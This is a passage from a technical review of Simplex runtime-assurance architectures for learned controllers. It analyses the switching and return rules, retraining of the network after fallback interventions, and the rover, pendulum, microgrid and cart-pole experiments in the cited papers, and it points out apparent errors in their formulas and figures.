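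m × v_max × dt + d_safe + d_br + ε

away. Here v_max is the top speed, dt is the control step, d_safe is the 0.2 m gap, d_br is the braking distance from top speed and ε is the 0.01 m allowance for the sensors' blind spots. With m = 5, the threshold is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81 m, against a forward threshold of 0.41 m at top speed. The rover can get at most 0.08 m closer to an obstacle in one step, so it needs at least five steps to cover the 0.4 m between the thresholds. The network's first five commands therefore can't trigger a switch, whatever they are.

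The test ignores the rover's speed and direction, which can delay the network's return to control unnecessarily. In the middle of a corridor 1.5 m wide, for example, the rover, which is 0.2 m across, has 0.65 m on either side, and the network may drive it along the corridor at top speed. But the rover can never be 0.81 m from both walls, so if the fallback takes over there, the network can't regain control until the rover leaves the corridor.

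The rover's fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and drove for 70,974 steps in total, or about 156 steps (nearly 16 seconds) per affected run. The pendulum's fallback was in control for a similar number of steps, 160 per affected run, even though that system used the simulation test. Phan and colleagues had deliberately under-trained the pendulum's network, so the simulations probably kept showing that it would fail again.

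The general formula that Phan and colleagues print for this test appears to contain a mistake. It takes the supremum of the distances from the current state to the states where the network would trigger a switch, and returns control if that number exceeds a chosen threshold. The supremum is the distance to the farthest such state, but the test should depend on the nearest. Suppose the network triggers a switch near either end of a 10 m hallway. A rover 0.1 m from one end is already in a switching state, but the farthest switching state is almost 10 m away, so the printed test would return control. With an infimum, the distance is zero and the fallback keeps control. The test in the rover experiment uses the nearest obstacle, so the mistake doesn't affect that experiment.

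### Does the return test affect safety?

Phan and colleagues require that whenever the return test is true, the forward condition must be false for every possible command. Their claim that the choice of return test does not affect safety holds only for tests that meet this requirement, because their switching rule checks the forward condition only if the network was in control at the previous step. When control returns to the network, the fallback was in control at the previous step, so the network's first command reaches the plant unchecked.

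The rover's distance test meets the requirement. The simulation test guarantees less, because it only covers the command the network gave in the simulation. That is enough if the network always gives the same command in the same state, but Phan and colleagues also allow networks that choose commands at random. Such a network could pass the simulation with one command and then send another.

Damare and colleagues use the same kind of switching rule with a weaker return test. With h the barrier certificate, ḣ its rate of change and η the control period, the test requires that

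h(x) ≥ m η |ḣ(x)|,

and that no command could take the state out of its operating range within m steps. If h kept changing at its current rate, it would stay non-negative for at least m steps. Damare and colleagues call this test a heuristic and justify it by saying that it doesn't affect safety. But the rate has no network command in it, so it presumably describes the plant under the fallback, which is driving at that moment. The network's first command could change h much faster.

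The rover example shows that the test can allow an unsafe step. The rover's spare room works as a barrier certificate for the braking fallback because it is negative in every unsafe state and stays constant while the rover brakes straight towards a wall. Its rate of change is then zero, so the inequality holds for any m as soon as the fallback takes over. Take the rover from the flipping example after one step of braking, at 0.64 m/s and 0.378 m from the wall. If the operating range allows distances down to zero and speeds up to 1.2 m/s in either direction, the state passes the other part of the test for m = 2. The network regains control and accelerates as hard as it can. One step later the rover is travelling at 0.8 m/s and is 0.306 m from the wall. The module now switches back to braking, but the rover needs 0.2 m to stop, so it comes to rest 0.106 m from the wall instead of the required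 0.2 m.

Damare and colleagues mention a stricter test that uses the largest rate of change over the whole operating range, which they avoid because it might leave the fallback in charge for too long. There is a cheaper way to close the gap: check the forward condition at every step, whichever controller was in charge before. The network's command then reaches the plant only if

- the forward condition is false for that command, and
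- the network was already in control or the return test is true.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the forward test as checking one interval under the advanced controller and the fallback from then on, so it doesn't matter which controller was active before. With this change, every command that reaches the plant has either passed the forward test or come from the fallback, so the induction from the original design applies again. The return test then affects only performance, as both groups claim.

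### How long the fallback stays in charge

Damare and colleagues measured how m affects the time between a forward switch and the return of control. They started the microgrid from states in which an attack algorithm had made the network give an unsafe command. The table shows the average number of control steps, each 3.2 ms long, for which the fallback stayed in charge.

| Power sources | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
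|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, connected to the main grid | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Solar panels and diesel generator | 7 | 13 | 17 |
| Solar panels, diesel generator and battery | 8 | 14 | 19 |

The averages come from only 8, 6 and 5 starting states respectively. Even the longest average, 19 steps, is about 61 ms, so the larger values of m are only a small disadvantage for the microgrid. A longer interval also gives the system more time to retrain the network before the network regains control. The system kept the voltage within its limits in all of these runs, but 19 starting states are too few to show that the gap in the switching rule is harmless.

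Interventions can also be short in vehicles. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the high-performance controller of a path-following system needed about one intervention per run, and the longest lasted 1.05 s (21 control steps).

### A return rule that ignores the network

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) prove that a system built with *SOTER*, their programming framework for robots, stays safe when control returns to the advanced controller. They tested the framework on drones. Every Δ seconds, its decision module computes all the states the plant could reach in the next 2Δ seconds under any commands, without using the advanced controller's proposed command. It switches to the fallback if any of these states lies outside a safe set. The fallback must be able to keep the plant in this set forever, so the set serves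 as the recoverable region.

Control returns when the plant enters a smaller set, which Desai and colleagues call φ_safer. This set must meet two conditions.

1. From any state in φ_safer, no sequence of commands can take the plant out of the safe set within 2Δ.
2. From any safe state, the fallback brings the plant into φ_safer after some finite time and keeps it there for at least Δ.

The first condition makes the return safe without a check of the first command, because the module runs again before any command could do damage. The safety proof doesn't need the second condition, which only ensures that the advanced controller eventually gets control back. A fallback that can only brake doesn't meet the second condition. If it stops the rover 0.22 m from a wall, the rover stays there, and the advanced controller never regains control because two steps of full acceleration could take the rover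 out of the recoverable region. The fallback has to drive the rover away from the wall, as Phan and colleagues' fallback does.

With Δ = 0.1 s, the first condition puts the rover's return threshold at 0.57 m at top speed and about 0.27 m at a standstill. Phan and colleagues describe SOTER's rule as more conservative than theirs because it ignores how the advanced controller behaves. This is true of their simulation test, which can return control near a wall to a network that is about to turn away. But their distance test also allows for any command, and it is stricter than SOTER's rule because it covers five steps instead of two. The rover in the 1.5 m corridor would return to network control under SOTER's rule.

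SOTER's conditions do less to prevent flipping, since they guarantee the advanced controller only one period Δ in control. With the largest φ_safer that the first condition allows, the return test is the exact negation of the forward test. If the advanced controller regained control of a rover 0.57 m from a wall at top speed and kept going, it would lose control again one step later. Desai and colleagues leave the choice of φ_safer and Δ to the programmer, and warn that a large φ_safer can make switching more frequent.

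### Giving an adapting controller time to recover

Some controllers adapt to faults as they run, which may take time. Suppose one of a spacecraft's actuators starts pushing in the wrong direction. An adaptive controller can work this out from how the spacecraft responds, but the spacecraft turns the wrong way until then. A monitor that switches to the fallback at the first sign of trouble and never switches back stops a recovery that would have succeeded.

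In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) found that a safety shield that stayed on once triggered could suppress even a capable learned controller. In a simulated spacecraft, the learned controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4% of faults that changed its strength, as long as the faults were within the range used in training. A conventional controller that didn't account for faults recovered from none. Shojaei's solution is a recovery-deadline certificate that accounts for the controller still adapting. With it, the controller stayed 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught failures to recover.

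The certificate relies on split-conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets a limit using examples kept separate from training. For a deadline, the basic calculation is short. Record how long n successful recoveries took, and choose the share α of future successful recoveries that the deadline may cut off. Sort the times and take the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 recorded recoveries and α = 0.05, the deadline is the 95th shortest time. If the next successful recovery is like the recorded ones, its time is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the first 95, and so meets the deadline, is at least 95%. If the controller hasn't recovered by then, the fallback takes over.

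This guarantee is weaker than the one from the Simplex induction, which covers every step of every run. The deadline can be expected to interrupt up to one in 20 recoveries that would have succeeded, and it does not limit how far the plant strays during the attempt. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) makes the same point about a conformal failure detector, whose calibration bounds false alarms on successful runs but does not guarantee that the detector catches failures or that intervening is safe.

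The calculation also assumes that the recorded and future recoveries are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. *Neural Barriers* (2026), which uses conformal prediction in a safety controller, describes this as a strong assumption for time series. Recovery times can change as hardware ages or the controller learns, and the guarantee then no longer holds for the old deadline.

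Even accurate calibration may not make a system safe. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, points out that the overall success rate of conformal predictions doesn't determine how often a system errs when it acts. In a car-following example from *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), one filter's error bounds were meant to hold 90% of the time. They held about 90% of the time early in each episode and 87% later, but only 143 of 180 episodes were safe.

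A designer can let the forward test overrule a statistical deadline, which keeps the absolute guarantee. The controller then has until the deadline to recover, but only while each of its commands leaves the plant in the recoverable region. This limit is needed because, as *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) explains, a monitor that reacts only once the plant has left that region is too late. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) uses a similar principle without statistics. The robot's main controller runs unfiltered, and the guarantee holds as long as a certified switch to the recovery mode is possible. For the spacecraft, finding the right limit is difficult because the fault changes the plant and therefore the recoverable region.

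## Retraining the network after an intervention

Each override by the decision module provides an example of the network's mistakes. In the Neural Simplex Architecture, Phan and colleagues use these examples to retrain the network while the fallback controller operates the system.

### Reinforcement learning and the replay buffer

The retraining uses reinforcement learning. The designer's formula assigns a reward to each control step, and the return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Phan and colleagues use deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that trains two networks, the controller and a critic. The controller turns a state s into a command π(s). The critic estimates Q(s, a), the return if the plant receives command a in state s and the controller chooses every later command.

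DDPG keeps its experience in a replay buffer, a store of samples. Each sample consists of a state s, a command a, the reward r and the next state s′. In each update, DDPG draws a random batch of samples and moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) for each one towards

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

where γ is slightly below 1. It then changes the controller's weights so that the critic rates its commands higher. This formula doesn't depend on who chose the command a, so DDPG can learn from commands that the plant never received, provided that a simulation supplies r and s′. Researchers call such algorithms off-policy. On-policy algorithms learn from the choices of the current network.

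### The adaptation module

The adaptation module retrains the network. At every control step in which the fallback is in control, the module does the following.

1. It computes the network's command a for the plant's current state s. The network is in shadow mode, so the plant receives the fallback's command instead.
2. It adds a random number, the exploration noise, to a.
3. It simulates the plant for one step to find the state s′ that a would lead to.
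4. It applies the forward switching condition to a. If the condition is true, the reward r is a large negative number. Otherwise, r measures how well the command performs.
5. It adds the sample to the replay buffer and runs one update of the network's weights.

The module also stores the command that triggered the switch, so the buffer contains the network's actual mistake.

For the rover, the reward is −20,000 for an unrecoverable command and 10,000 for reaching the target. Every other step has a reward of −1 − 20D, where D is the distance to the target in metres. Suppose the rover from the earlier examples is travelling at 0.8 m/s, 0.45 m from a wall, and its target is 3 m away. If the network proposes to hold its speed, the simulated rover ends the step 0.37 m from the wall, inside the 0.41 m limit, and the reward is −20,000. If the network proposes to brake at half strength, the command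 passes the test and the reward is −61. The critic can learn from these two samples that holding speed is much worse here, without the real rover ever doing it.

The penalty has to be large because the rover loses points on every ordinary step, and its training runs end after an unrecoverable command. With a small penalty, the network could score highest by triggering a switch immediately. The pendulum's reward avoids this problem by giving up to 10 points for each step. An unrecoverable command earns 0 and ends the run, so the penalty is the loss of all later rewards.

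Phan and colleagues tried several versions of the module and preferred three choices, though they give no figures for the comparisons.

- They start with the replay buffer from the network's initial training. The new samples replace the old ones gradually, which makes the retraining more stable, and the module can begin at once instead of waiting for enough new samples.
- They add exploration noise, but only in shadow mode. Sending noisy commands to the plant would make it perform worse.
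- They collect samples at every step, including those in which the network drives. This gives the buffer more varied samples.

In all versions, the weights change only while the fallback drives.

### Why retraining can't make the plant unsafe

The safety argument for Simplex covers any command in any recoverable state, so it holds whatever the weights become. If an update ruined the network, the forward switching condition would be true more often and the fallback controller would be in control more of the time. The retraining program doesn't have to be correct, but it must not be able to alter or delay the decision module.

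Retraining makes one existing problem worse. The published switching rule lets the network's first command after a return reach the plant unchecked, and the simulation-based return test makes up for this by predicting what the network will do. If the last update finishes after that test, the network that takes over isn't the one the test simulated. When Damare and colleagues used the adaptation module on their microgrid, retraining on a laptop finished on average 0.285 ms after the return test became true. Their return test doesn't simulate the network, but a design whose test does should either freeze the weights before running the test or check the forward condition at every step.

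No similar argument guarantees that retraining improves the network. Phan and colleagues list statistical bounds on the improvement as future work, so the case for retraining depends on experiments.

### Penalizing unsafe commands or replacing them

In many designs for safe reinforcement learning, a monitor replaces an unsafe command with a safe one, the learning algorithm records the replacement as if the network had chosen it, and the run continues. Phan and colleagues compared this method with their own, which records the network's command with a penalty and ends the run safely.

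They trained small networks to balance the inverted pendulum for a million steps each, using DDPG and an on-policy algorithm, TRPO. They then tested every network without a monitor from the same 1,000 random starting states. A run ended at the first unrecoverable command or after 500 steps.

| What the algorithm recorded after an unrecoverable command | DDPG: failed runs | DDPG: average steps | TRPO: failed runs | TRPO: average steps |
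|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's command, with a penalty | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| The fallback's command | 1,000 | 14.6 | 1,000 | 15.2 |
| A random recoverable command | 1,000 | 14 | 1,000 | 1.9 |

Phan and colleagues report an average return of 183 for those runs, but a step earns at most 10 points, so 1.9 steps can't earn more than 19. The 1.9 must be a misprint or belong with a different return. The failure counts don't depend on it.

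The replacement method fails here because the samples contain no dangerous commands. If the critic wrongly rates a dangerous command highly, the controller moves towards that command, the monitor replaces it, and the buffer receives another sample of a safe command, so no sample ever corrects the critic's error. With penalties, the first dangerous command produces a sample that corrects the error.

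The pendulum's reward probably made the problem more severe. It is

10 − 10v² − (1 − cos θ),

where v is the cart's speed in m/s and θ is the tilt. A tilt of 15 degrees, the safety limit, costs only 0.034 points, about as much as moving the cart at 6 cm/s. A network that doesn't lose anything when the monitor steps in can therefore score well by keeping the cart still while the monitor keeps the rod up. Such a network would drop the rod soon after the monitor disappears, which fits the runs of about 15 steps.

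The test gives little information about a network that keeps its monitor. In a Simplex system, the fallback would have taken over at the first unrecoverable command and the run would have continued safely, so a failure only means that the network needed the monitor.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that needing the monitor doesn't have to reduce performance. It treats the monitor as part of the environment. The learning algorithm records the network's own command together with the reward and next state that the replacement produced. An unsafe command then has the same effect as its replacement, and the network faces an ordinary learning problem. The paper proves that a network that comes within ε of the best possible return in this problem also comes within ε of the best safe controller, as long as it keeps the same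 monitor.

The theorem requires a perfect monitor, which intervenes only when a command would take the plant out of the largest set of states that any controller could keep safe. A Simplex module uses the recoverable region of one fallback, which is usually smaller, so the network could at best do as well as that module allows. The theorem also requires the learning algorithm to converge, which is often not guaranteed for deep networks. In Oh and colleagues' experiments on simulated tasks, the monitored networks had no safety violations during training and performed as well as or better than networks trained without a monitor.

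### The rover

Phan and colleagues trained the rover's network for 5 million steps in a fixed field of 12 round obstacles. The rover started at random places in a 10 m square, and the target was at the centre. They then ran the whole system from 10,000 random starting states. The fallback took over in 456 of these runs, which gave about 71,000 retraining updates, one for each step the fallback drove.

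To measure the effect of retraining, they tested saved versions of the network from the same 1,000 starting states, with no monitor or fallback. They also continued the original network's initial training to see whether more of it would have helped as much.

| | Initial network | 20,000 retraining updates | 50,000 retraining updates | 71,000 retraining updates | 3 million more ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
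| Runs with an unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 | 78 |
| Runs that ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 | 43 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 | 879 |
| Average return | −9,137 | −9,969 | −5,315 | −684 | −3,320 |

The number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell at every stage of the retraining. The 456 switches in 10,000 runs are consistent with this decline, because 4.6% lies between the initial failure rate of 10% and the final 0.8%. Performance improved less steadily. After 20,000 updates, the average return was worse than before retraining and more runs timed out, although Phan and colleagues write that performance increases with the number of updates.

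They attribute the advantage over ordinary training to where the samples come from. Initial training starts each run from a random state, while retraining concentrates on states near the switching boundary, where the network makes its mistakes. However, the comparison overstates the advantage of retraining because it counts updates and not samples. The module collected samples at every step of the 10,000 runs. At roughly 140 steps per run, that is about 1.4 million new samples, more than the buffer's capacity of one million. The retrained network therefore had far more new experience than the figure of 71,000 suggests, though still less than 3 million steps.

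Chance may also have played a part. After 71,000 more steps of ordinary training, the network reached the target in 668 of the 1,000 runs, down from 865, and in 814 after a million steps. Swings this large make it hard to judge a method from one training run, and Phan and colleagues report one retrained network per case study. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, stress that comparisons of learning methods should average over several random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Phan and colleagues also tested the rover in the same obstacle field where it had trained, so their figures don't show how well the improvement carries over to a new field.

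### The pendulum and the artificial pancreas

In the other two case studies, Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped the initial training early, so that the network would give unrecoverable commands.

After 500,000 training steps, the pendulum's network gave an unrecoverable command in 976 of 1,000 test runs without a monitor. The whole system then ran from 2,000 starting states, and the fallback took over in 28 runs, only one of which was in the second thousand. After 4,477 updates, the network gave no unrecoverable commands in the same 1,000 tests, and its average return had risen from 1,711 to 4,547.

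A network that fails in nearly every run should trigger 28 switches in about 29 runs. There were at most 28 switches in all 2,000 runs, so if the starting states were similar, the retraining must have fixed most of the problem within the first few dozen. This is fast, but the task was easy. In the comparison of training methods, a network with the same design had no failures after a million steps of ordinary training with penalties. The experiment shows that retraining can finish training an undertrained network, but not that it can fix the rare mistakes of a well-trained one.

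The artificial pancreas's network was trained for 107,000 steps and reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 tests. Phan and colleagues argue that such weak controllers can arise in practice, for example when the patient's body differs from the model used in training. When the system ran with retraining from 10,000 starting states, the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The retrained network passed all 1,000 tests, and its average return was 2.9 times higher than before.

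The adaptation module updates the network at every step in which the fallback is in control, so 250 runs with a switch should give at least 250 updates, but Phan and colleagues report 61. Either one of the numbers is wrong or they counted updates differently in this study. The published reward for the pancreas is also puzzling, because it depends only on the blood glucose level after each step and has no penalty for triggering the forward condition. Phan and colleagues may have added the penalty separately. If they didn't, the network learned to avoid unrecoverable commands without it, even though the method depends on it.

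### Retraining on a microgrid

Damare and colleagues' microgrid experiments test the harder case of a network that rarely fails. The reward is −1,000 for a command that triggers the forward condition, 100 for a voltage close to its target, and otherwise a penalty proportional to the square of the voltage error. Out of 100,000 starting states, their attack algorithm found only 8 failures with solar panels alone, 6 with the diesel generator added and 5 with the battery as well. Each failure led to a safety violation when the network controlled the microgrid alone, but not when the fallback could take over.

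Damare and colleagues then retrained the network on each of these states in turn, starting with the weights from the previous state. They did this for three values of m, which controls how long the fallback runs before control returns to the network. With m = 2, the fallback ran for 40 to 56 steps in total, depending on the power sources, and the retrained network still failed from some of the states. With m = 3 (70 to 88 steps) and m = 4 (95 to 128 steps), it no longer failed from any of them. This may be because the module gets more updates when the fallback runs longer.

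Retraining also made the network slightly faster in ordinary conditions. With only the solar panels, it brought the voltage to its target in 60.4 ms on average, compared with 67.5 ms before.

Damare and colleagues tested the safety of each retrained network only on the few states they had used to retrain it, so another attack might find new states that make it fail.

### Whose commands should the network learn from?

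Damare and colleagues also tried retraining the network on the fallback's actual commands instead of the network's simulated ones. At each step, the module records the fallback's command with the reward and next state that the real plant produced. They found the benefits comparable and preferred this method because it needs no simulation or model of the plant. Phan and colleagues, by contrast, never put the fallback's commands in a training sample.

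Phan and colleagues argue that a network trained by supervised learning on the fallback's commands learns to imitate the fallback and loses performance. This argument applies less to DDPG, which uses the fallback's commands only to learn how good they are. If the critic rates another command higher, training moves the controller towards that one.

Their pendulum experiment is a stronger reason, since every network trained on the fallback's replacement commands failed. But those networks trained without penalized samples. Damare and colleagues always add the network's unrecoverable command to the buffer with its penalty, and their buffer already contains penalized samples from the initial training. The two results are compatible if the harm comes from leaving out the bad commands rather than from including the fallback's good ones.

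The microgrid experiment can't settle the matter, because the new samples probably had very little influence. The initial training used a million samples, and each update drew a random batch of 200. If the buffer still held all of those samples and the batch size stayed the same, the longest retraining, with 128 updates, would draw 25,600 samples, of which fewer than two on average would be new. Nearly all of the change in the network would then come from old samples, so it would hardly matter whose commands the new ones contained. Damare and colleagues also publish only one set of retraining results, not separate results for each method.

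The outcomes of the fallback's commands come from the real plant, while a shadow-mode sample is only as accurate as the simulation. But a shadow-mode sample tests what the network would do, and it can reveal a second mistake while the fallback is still recovering from the first. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) also uses a verified controller as a teacher, for a network that keeps learning on the real plant.

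### Does the network come to depend on the monitor?

A network trained with a monitor may learn to rely on it. Hamilton and colleagues studied this by training 880 networks on a simulated pendulum and on simulated spacecraft docking in two and in three dimensions. They used 10 random seeds for each setting and tested the networks with and without the monitor. They concluded that networks sometimes become dependent on the monitor, that this varies with the seed, and that it is less likely if the network loses reward whenever the monitor intervenes.

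In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) found a clearer pattern on a task in which a simulated robot crosses a field of obstacles. Their monitor changes an unsafe command as little as possible, and the penalty grows with the size of the change. The table shows success rates from both studies. The docking results are for the on-policy algorithm PPO, with a Simplex monitor that simulates the fallback.

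| Task | Training | Tested with the monitor | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | Monitor only | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Monitor and penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Monitor only | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Monitor and penalty | 89% | 92% |
| Crossing an obstacle field | Monitor only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Crossing an obstacle field | Monitor and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

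The penalty reduced the dependence in all three tasks, but much of it remained in two-dimensional docking. The dependence also varied with the type of monitor. When Hamilton and colleagues used a monitor that compares the state with a region computed in advance, the networks trained without a penalty docked in two dimensions 85% of the time with the monitor and 83% without it.

In Yang and colleagues' task, a network trained with the penalty but no monitor succeeded in 91.9% of tests, almost as often as the network trained with both, which succeeded in 92.7%. The monitor's main benefit was to prevent collisions during training. Yang and colleagues then ran a humanoid robot without a monitor, because noisy sensing and limited computing power make one hard to run on such a machine. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. In the simulated task, however, removing the monitor raised the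 failure rate from 1% to 7.3%, which is unacceptable for a system that needs a safety guarantee.

Hamilton and colleagues also tested the replacement method, in which the algorithm records the monitor's command as the network's own. With PPO on the pendulum, the network triggered about 28 interventions per run of 200 steps, and without the monitor its runs lasted only 65 steps on average. This agrees with Phan and colleagues' result. But with SAC, an off-policy algorithm, the network hardly ever triggered the monitor, and all of its runs without the monitor lasted the full 200 steps. Phan and colleagues' networks failed with an off-policy algorithm too, so the choice of algorithm can't be the whole explanation. The rewards may account for the difference. In Hamilton and colleagues' version, tilting the rod by one radian takes away a fifth of the points for that step, so the reward favors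 keeping the rod upright even if the network never receives a penalty.

In Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, the networks that performed best most consistently were trained without a monitor and with a penalty for breaking the safety limits. That is an option only in simulation, where a crash does no harm. For training that has to stay safe, they recommend a monitor with a penalty for each intervention. They list the Neural Simplex Architecture's method as another setting to test, but didn't include it in their experiments.

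In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a network chooses both a command and how long to hold it. Holding commands longer reduces communication. Removing both the monitor's overrides and the penalty from training reduced the average time between commands from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a quadrotor. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the overrides and the penalty.

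Other recent designs let the network depend on its monitor. In *FAITH* (2026), the network learns with the monitor in place and its reward has no safety term, so that it can concentrate on the task and adapt to the interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same monitor during and after training, and the robot's network learns to avoid unnecessary overrides because they interfere with its task. Oh and colleagues' theorem supports this approach, but both designs use learned monitors, so they lack the proof that comes with a verified fallback.

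A Simplex system also keeps its monitor, so a network that depends on the monitor reduces performance but not safety. The loss can be larger than in these designs because their monitors can correct a command and let the network choose the next one, while an override in a Simplex system can leave the fallback in control for many steps, as it did with the rover. A penalty that trains the network to stay clear of the switching boundary is therefore more useful for the rover.

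## Fallback controllers recomputed around the current state

The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the network during operation but leaves the fallback controller unchanged. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* explains that fixing the fallback's gains limits its recoverable states to a single ellipsoid. The network then has to keep the plant's state inside that ellipsoid, even where different gains could recover the plant from further out. The ellipsoid is also only as accurate as the plant model used to compute it.

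L1-Simplex, an earlier design described in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), uses an adaptive controller as its fallback. This controller estimates the error in the linear model as it runs and compensates for it, if the error is bounded. Later designs compute new gains, or new parts of the recoverable region, while the system runs.

### A controller with a learned part and a linear part

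*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, by Hongpeng Cao, Yanbing Mao, Lui Sha and others, describes a controller that trains in a simulator and then keeps learning on the real machine. Cao and colleagues write the plant as

s(k+1) = A s(k) + B a(k) + f(s(k), a(k)),

where s is the state, a is the command, A and B are known matrices, and f is everything the linear model gets wrong.

Before deployment, a solver finds a gain matrix F and a matrix P by the matrix-inequality method used for the original pendulum. The states with sᵀPs ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, the safety envelope, that lies within the plant's limits. The number sᵀPs works like the pendulum's height function, so it is called the height here. The advanced controller adds a learned command to a linear one:

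a = a_learned + F s.

Its reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

r = sᵀHs − s′ᵀPs′, where H = (A + BF)ᵀP(A + BF),

plus a term for performance, such as saving energy. The number sᵀHs is the height that the linear model predicts for the next state if the linear part drives alone. The reward r is therefore positive when the plant ends up lower than that.

The solver chooses F and P so that sᵀHs is less than α times the current height, for a chosen α below 1. If r is at least α − 1 at every step, the plant never leaves the envelope, because the next height is sᵀHs − r, which is at most α − (α − 1) = 1. But no training method guarantees that the network will always keep r that high, so the system still needs a fallback.

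### Rebuilding the fallback at each takeover

The fallback, called the teacher in the paper, takes over when the height reaches a threshold ε below 1. Its gains come from the following steps.

1. Set a target s* = χ s(t), where s(t) is the state that triggered the takeover. With the value used in the experiments, χ = 0.25, the target is in the same direction from the balanced position as s(t), at a quarter of the distance.
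2. Build a new linear model from the current state.
3. Solve a set of matrix inequalities for a new gain F̂ and a new matrix P̂.
4. Send the plant the command F̂(s − s*) for τ control steps, called the dwell time, and then return control to the advanced controller.

The solver runs all the time, in parallel with the advanced controller, so that recent gains are ready when the trigger fires.

The recomputed model is more accurate than a fixed one when the plant is far from balance. Gravity's torque on a rod is proportional to sin θ, where θ is the tilt. A linear model for small tilts replaces sin θ with θ, which overstates the torque by about 12% at 0.8 radians. In the recomputed model, sin θ is written as (sin θ / θ) × θ, and the ratio is fixed at its current value, which is 0.90 at this tilt. The gravity term is then exact at that tilt and nearly right close to it.

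Around the target, the fallback has its own ellipsoid, called a patch:

(s − s*)ᵀP̂(s − s*) ≤ (1 − χ)² s(t)ᵀP̂s(t).

The triggering state is exactly on the edge of the patch.

### What the theorem guarantees

If the solver finds an F̂ and a P̂ that satisfy the inequalities, and the model error is bounded as explained below, the paper's theorem gives two results.

- In every step, the squared distance to the target, (s − s*)ᵀP̂(s − s*), shrinks to at most β times its previous value, where β is a chosen number below 1.
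- The patch lies inside the safety envelope if (1 − χ)²ηε + χ²ε ≤ 0.5, where η is a number slightly above 1 that limits how far P̂ may differ from P.

The plant therefore stays in the patch while the fallback controller is active, and every state in the patch is safe. In the cart-pole experiment, ε is 0.6 and η is 1.1, so the left side of the condition is 0.41.

The first result also gives the dwell time. The fallback needs at most ln(δ/d₀) / ln β steps, rounded up, to reduce the squared distance from d₀ to δ. Cao and colleagues use a dwell time of τ = 10 steps in both experiments. For the cart-pole, β appears to be 0.95, so ten steps (a third of a second) reduce the squared distance to 60% or less. If the trigger fired at a height of exactly 0.6, the height is at most 0.44 when the advanced controller regains control. For the walking robot, β appears to be 0.99, and the same calculation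 gives a height of up to 0.647, just under the threshold of 0.65. The fallback probably does better than its bound, but the theorem alone barely rules out an immediate second takeover.

### Does the bound cover "unknown unknowns"?

Let e = s − s* be the distance to the target and h(e) the unknown error that the model makes in one step. The theorem assumes that for any two points e₁ and e₂ in the patch,

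(h(e₁) − h(e₂))ᵀP(h(e₁) − h(e₂)) ≤ κ (e₁ − e₂)ᵀP(e₁ − e₂).

The designer chooses κ in advance, and the experiments use 0.02. The proof applies the bound in the form h(e)ᵀP h(e) ≤ κ eᵀPe. Taking square roots shows that, with κ = 0.02, the error in one step may be at most about 14% of the current distance to the target.

Cao and colleagues say their design tolerates "unknown unknowns", meaning events that nobody could predict. The proof doesn't depend on what causes an error, so it covers both ice and worn motors as long as the effect stays below 14%. A hard kick could exceed that limit, and the paper doesn't describe any way to check the limit during operation.

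The proof also requires the error to be zero at the target, which the assumption doesn't state and isn't true for the cart-pole. The fallback's command is zero at the target, but a tilted pole still falls there. Suppose the fallback takes over when the pole is motionless and tilted by 0.146 radians. Measuring distance as √(eᵀPe), the pole starts 0.58 from the target, where the allowed error is 0.08. At the target, the fall produces an error of about 0.03. This error alone doesn't push the plant out of the patch, but it is 40% of the allowed error at the edge. Within about 0.23 of the target, it exceeds the allowed error, so the theorem no longer shows that the plant keeps getting closer.

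### Gaps between the theorem and the running system

The trigger depends only on the state, so it reacts after a bad command has taken effect. The theorem assumes that the height is at most ε when the fallback takes over, but a plant that moves in steps will usually overshoot the threshold. The cart-pole has some margin for overshoot, since the patch stays inside the envelope for triggering heights up to 0.73.

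One command can overshoot by much more than that. Suppose the cart is moving forward at 0.5 m/s and the pole is upright but tipping backwards at 1.2 radians per second. The height is 0.19, far below the threshold. According to the paper's linear model, pushing the cart forward with the motor's full 30 N for one control step raises the height to 1.9, so the plant leaves the envelope before the fallback takes over. A well-trained controller is unlikely to send such a command, but the paper claims safety at every stage of learning. The designer could prevent this by limiting the command, or by predicting the next height before sending the command, as a forward switching condition does.

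The solver is another weak point, because it becomes one of the trusted components. It usually takes 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, while the cart-pole's control step lasts 0.033 seconds, so the latest gains may have been computed for an earlier state. Cao and colleagues say their inequalities account for delay, but the printed ones contain no term for it. The inequalities also don't limit the fallback's command, which could exceed the motor's maximum force. The researchers used a Python solver on the robot because it was easier to run in real time, although they found a MATLAB version more reliable. The system could at least check each solution, which only requires testing whether a few small matrices are positive definite.

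### The cart-pole and the walking robot

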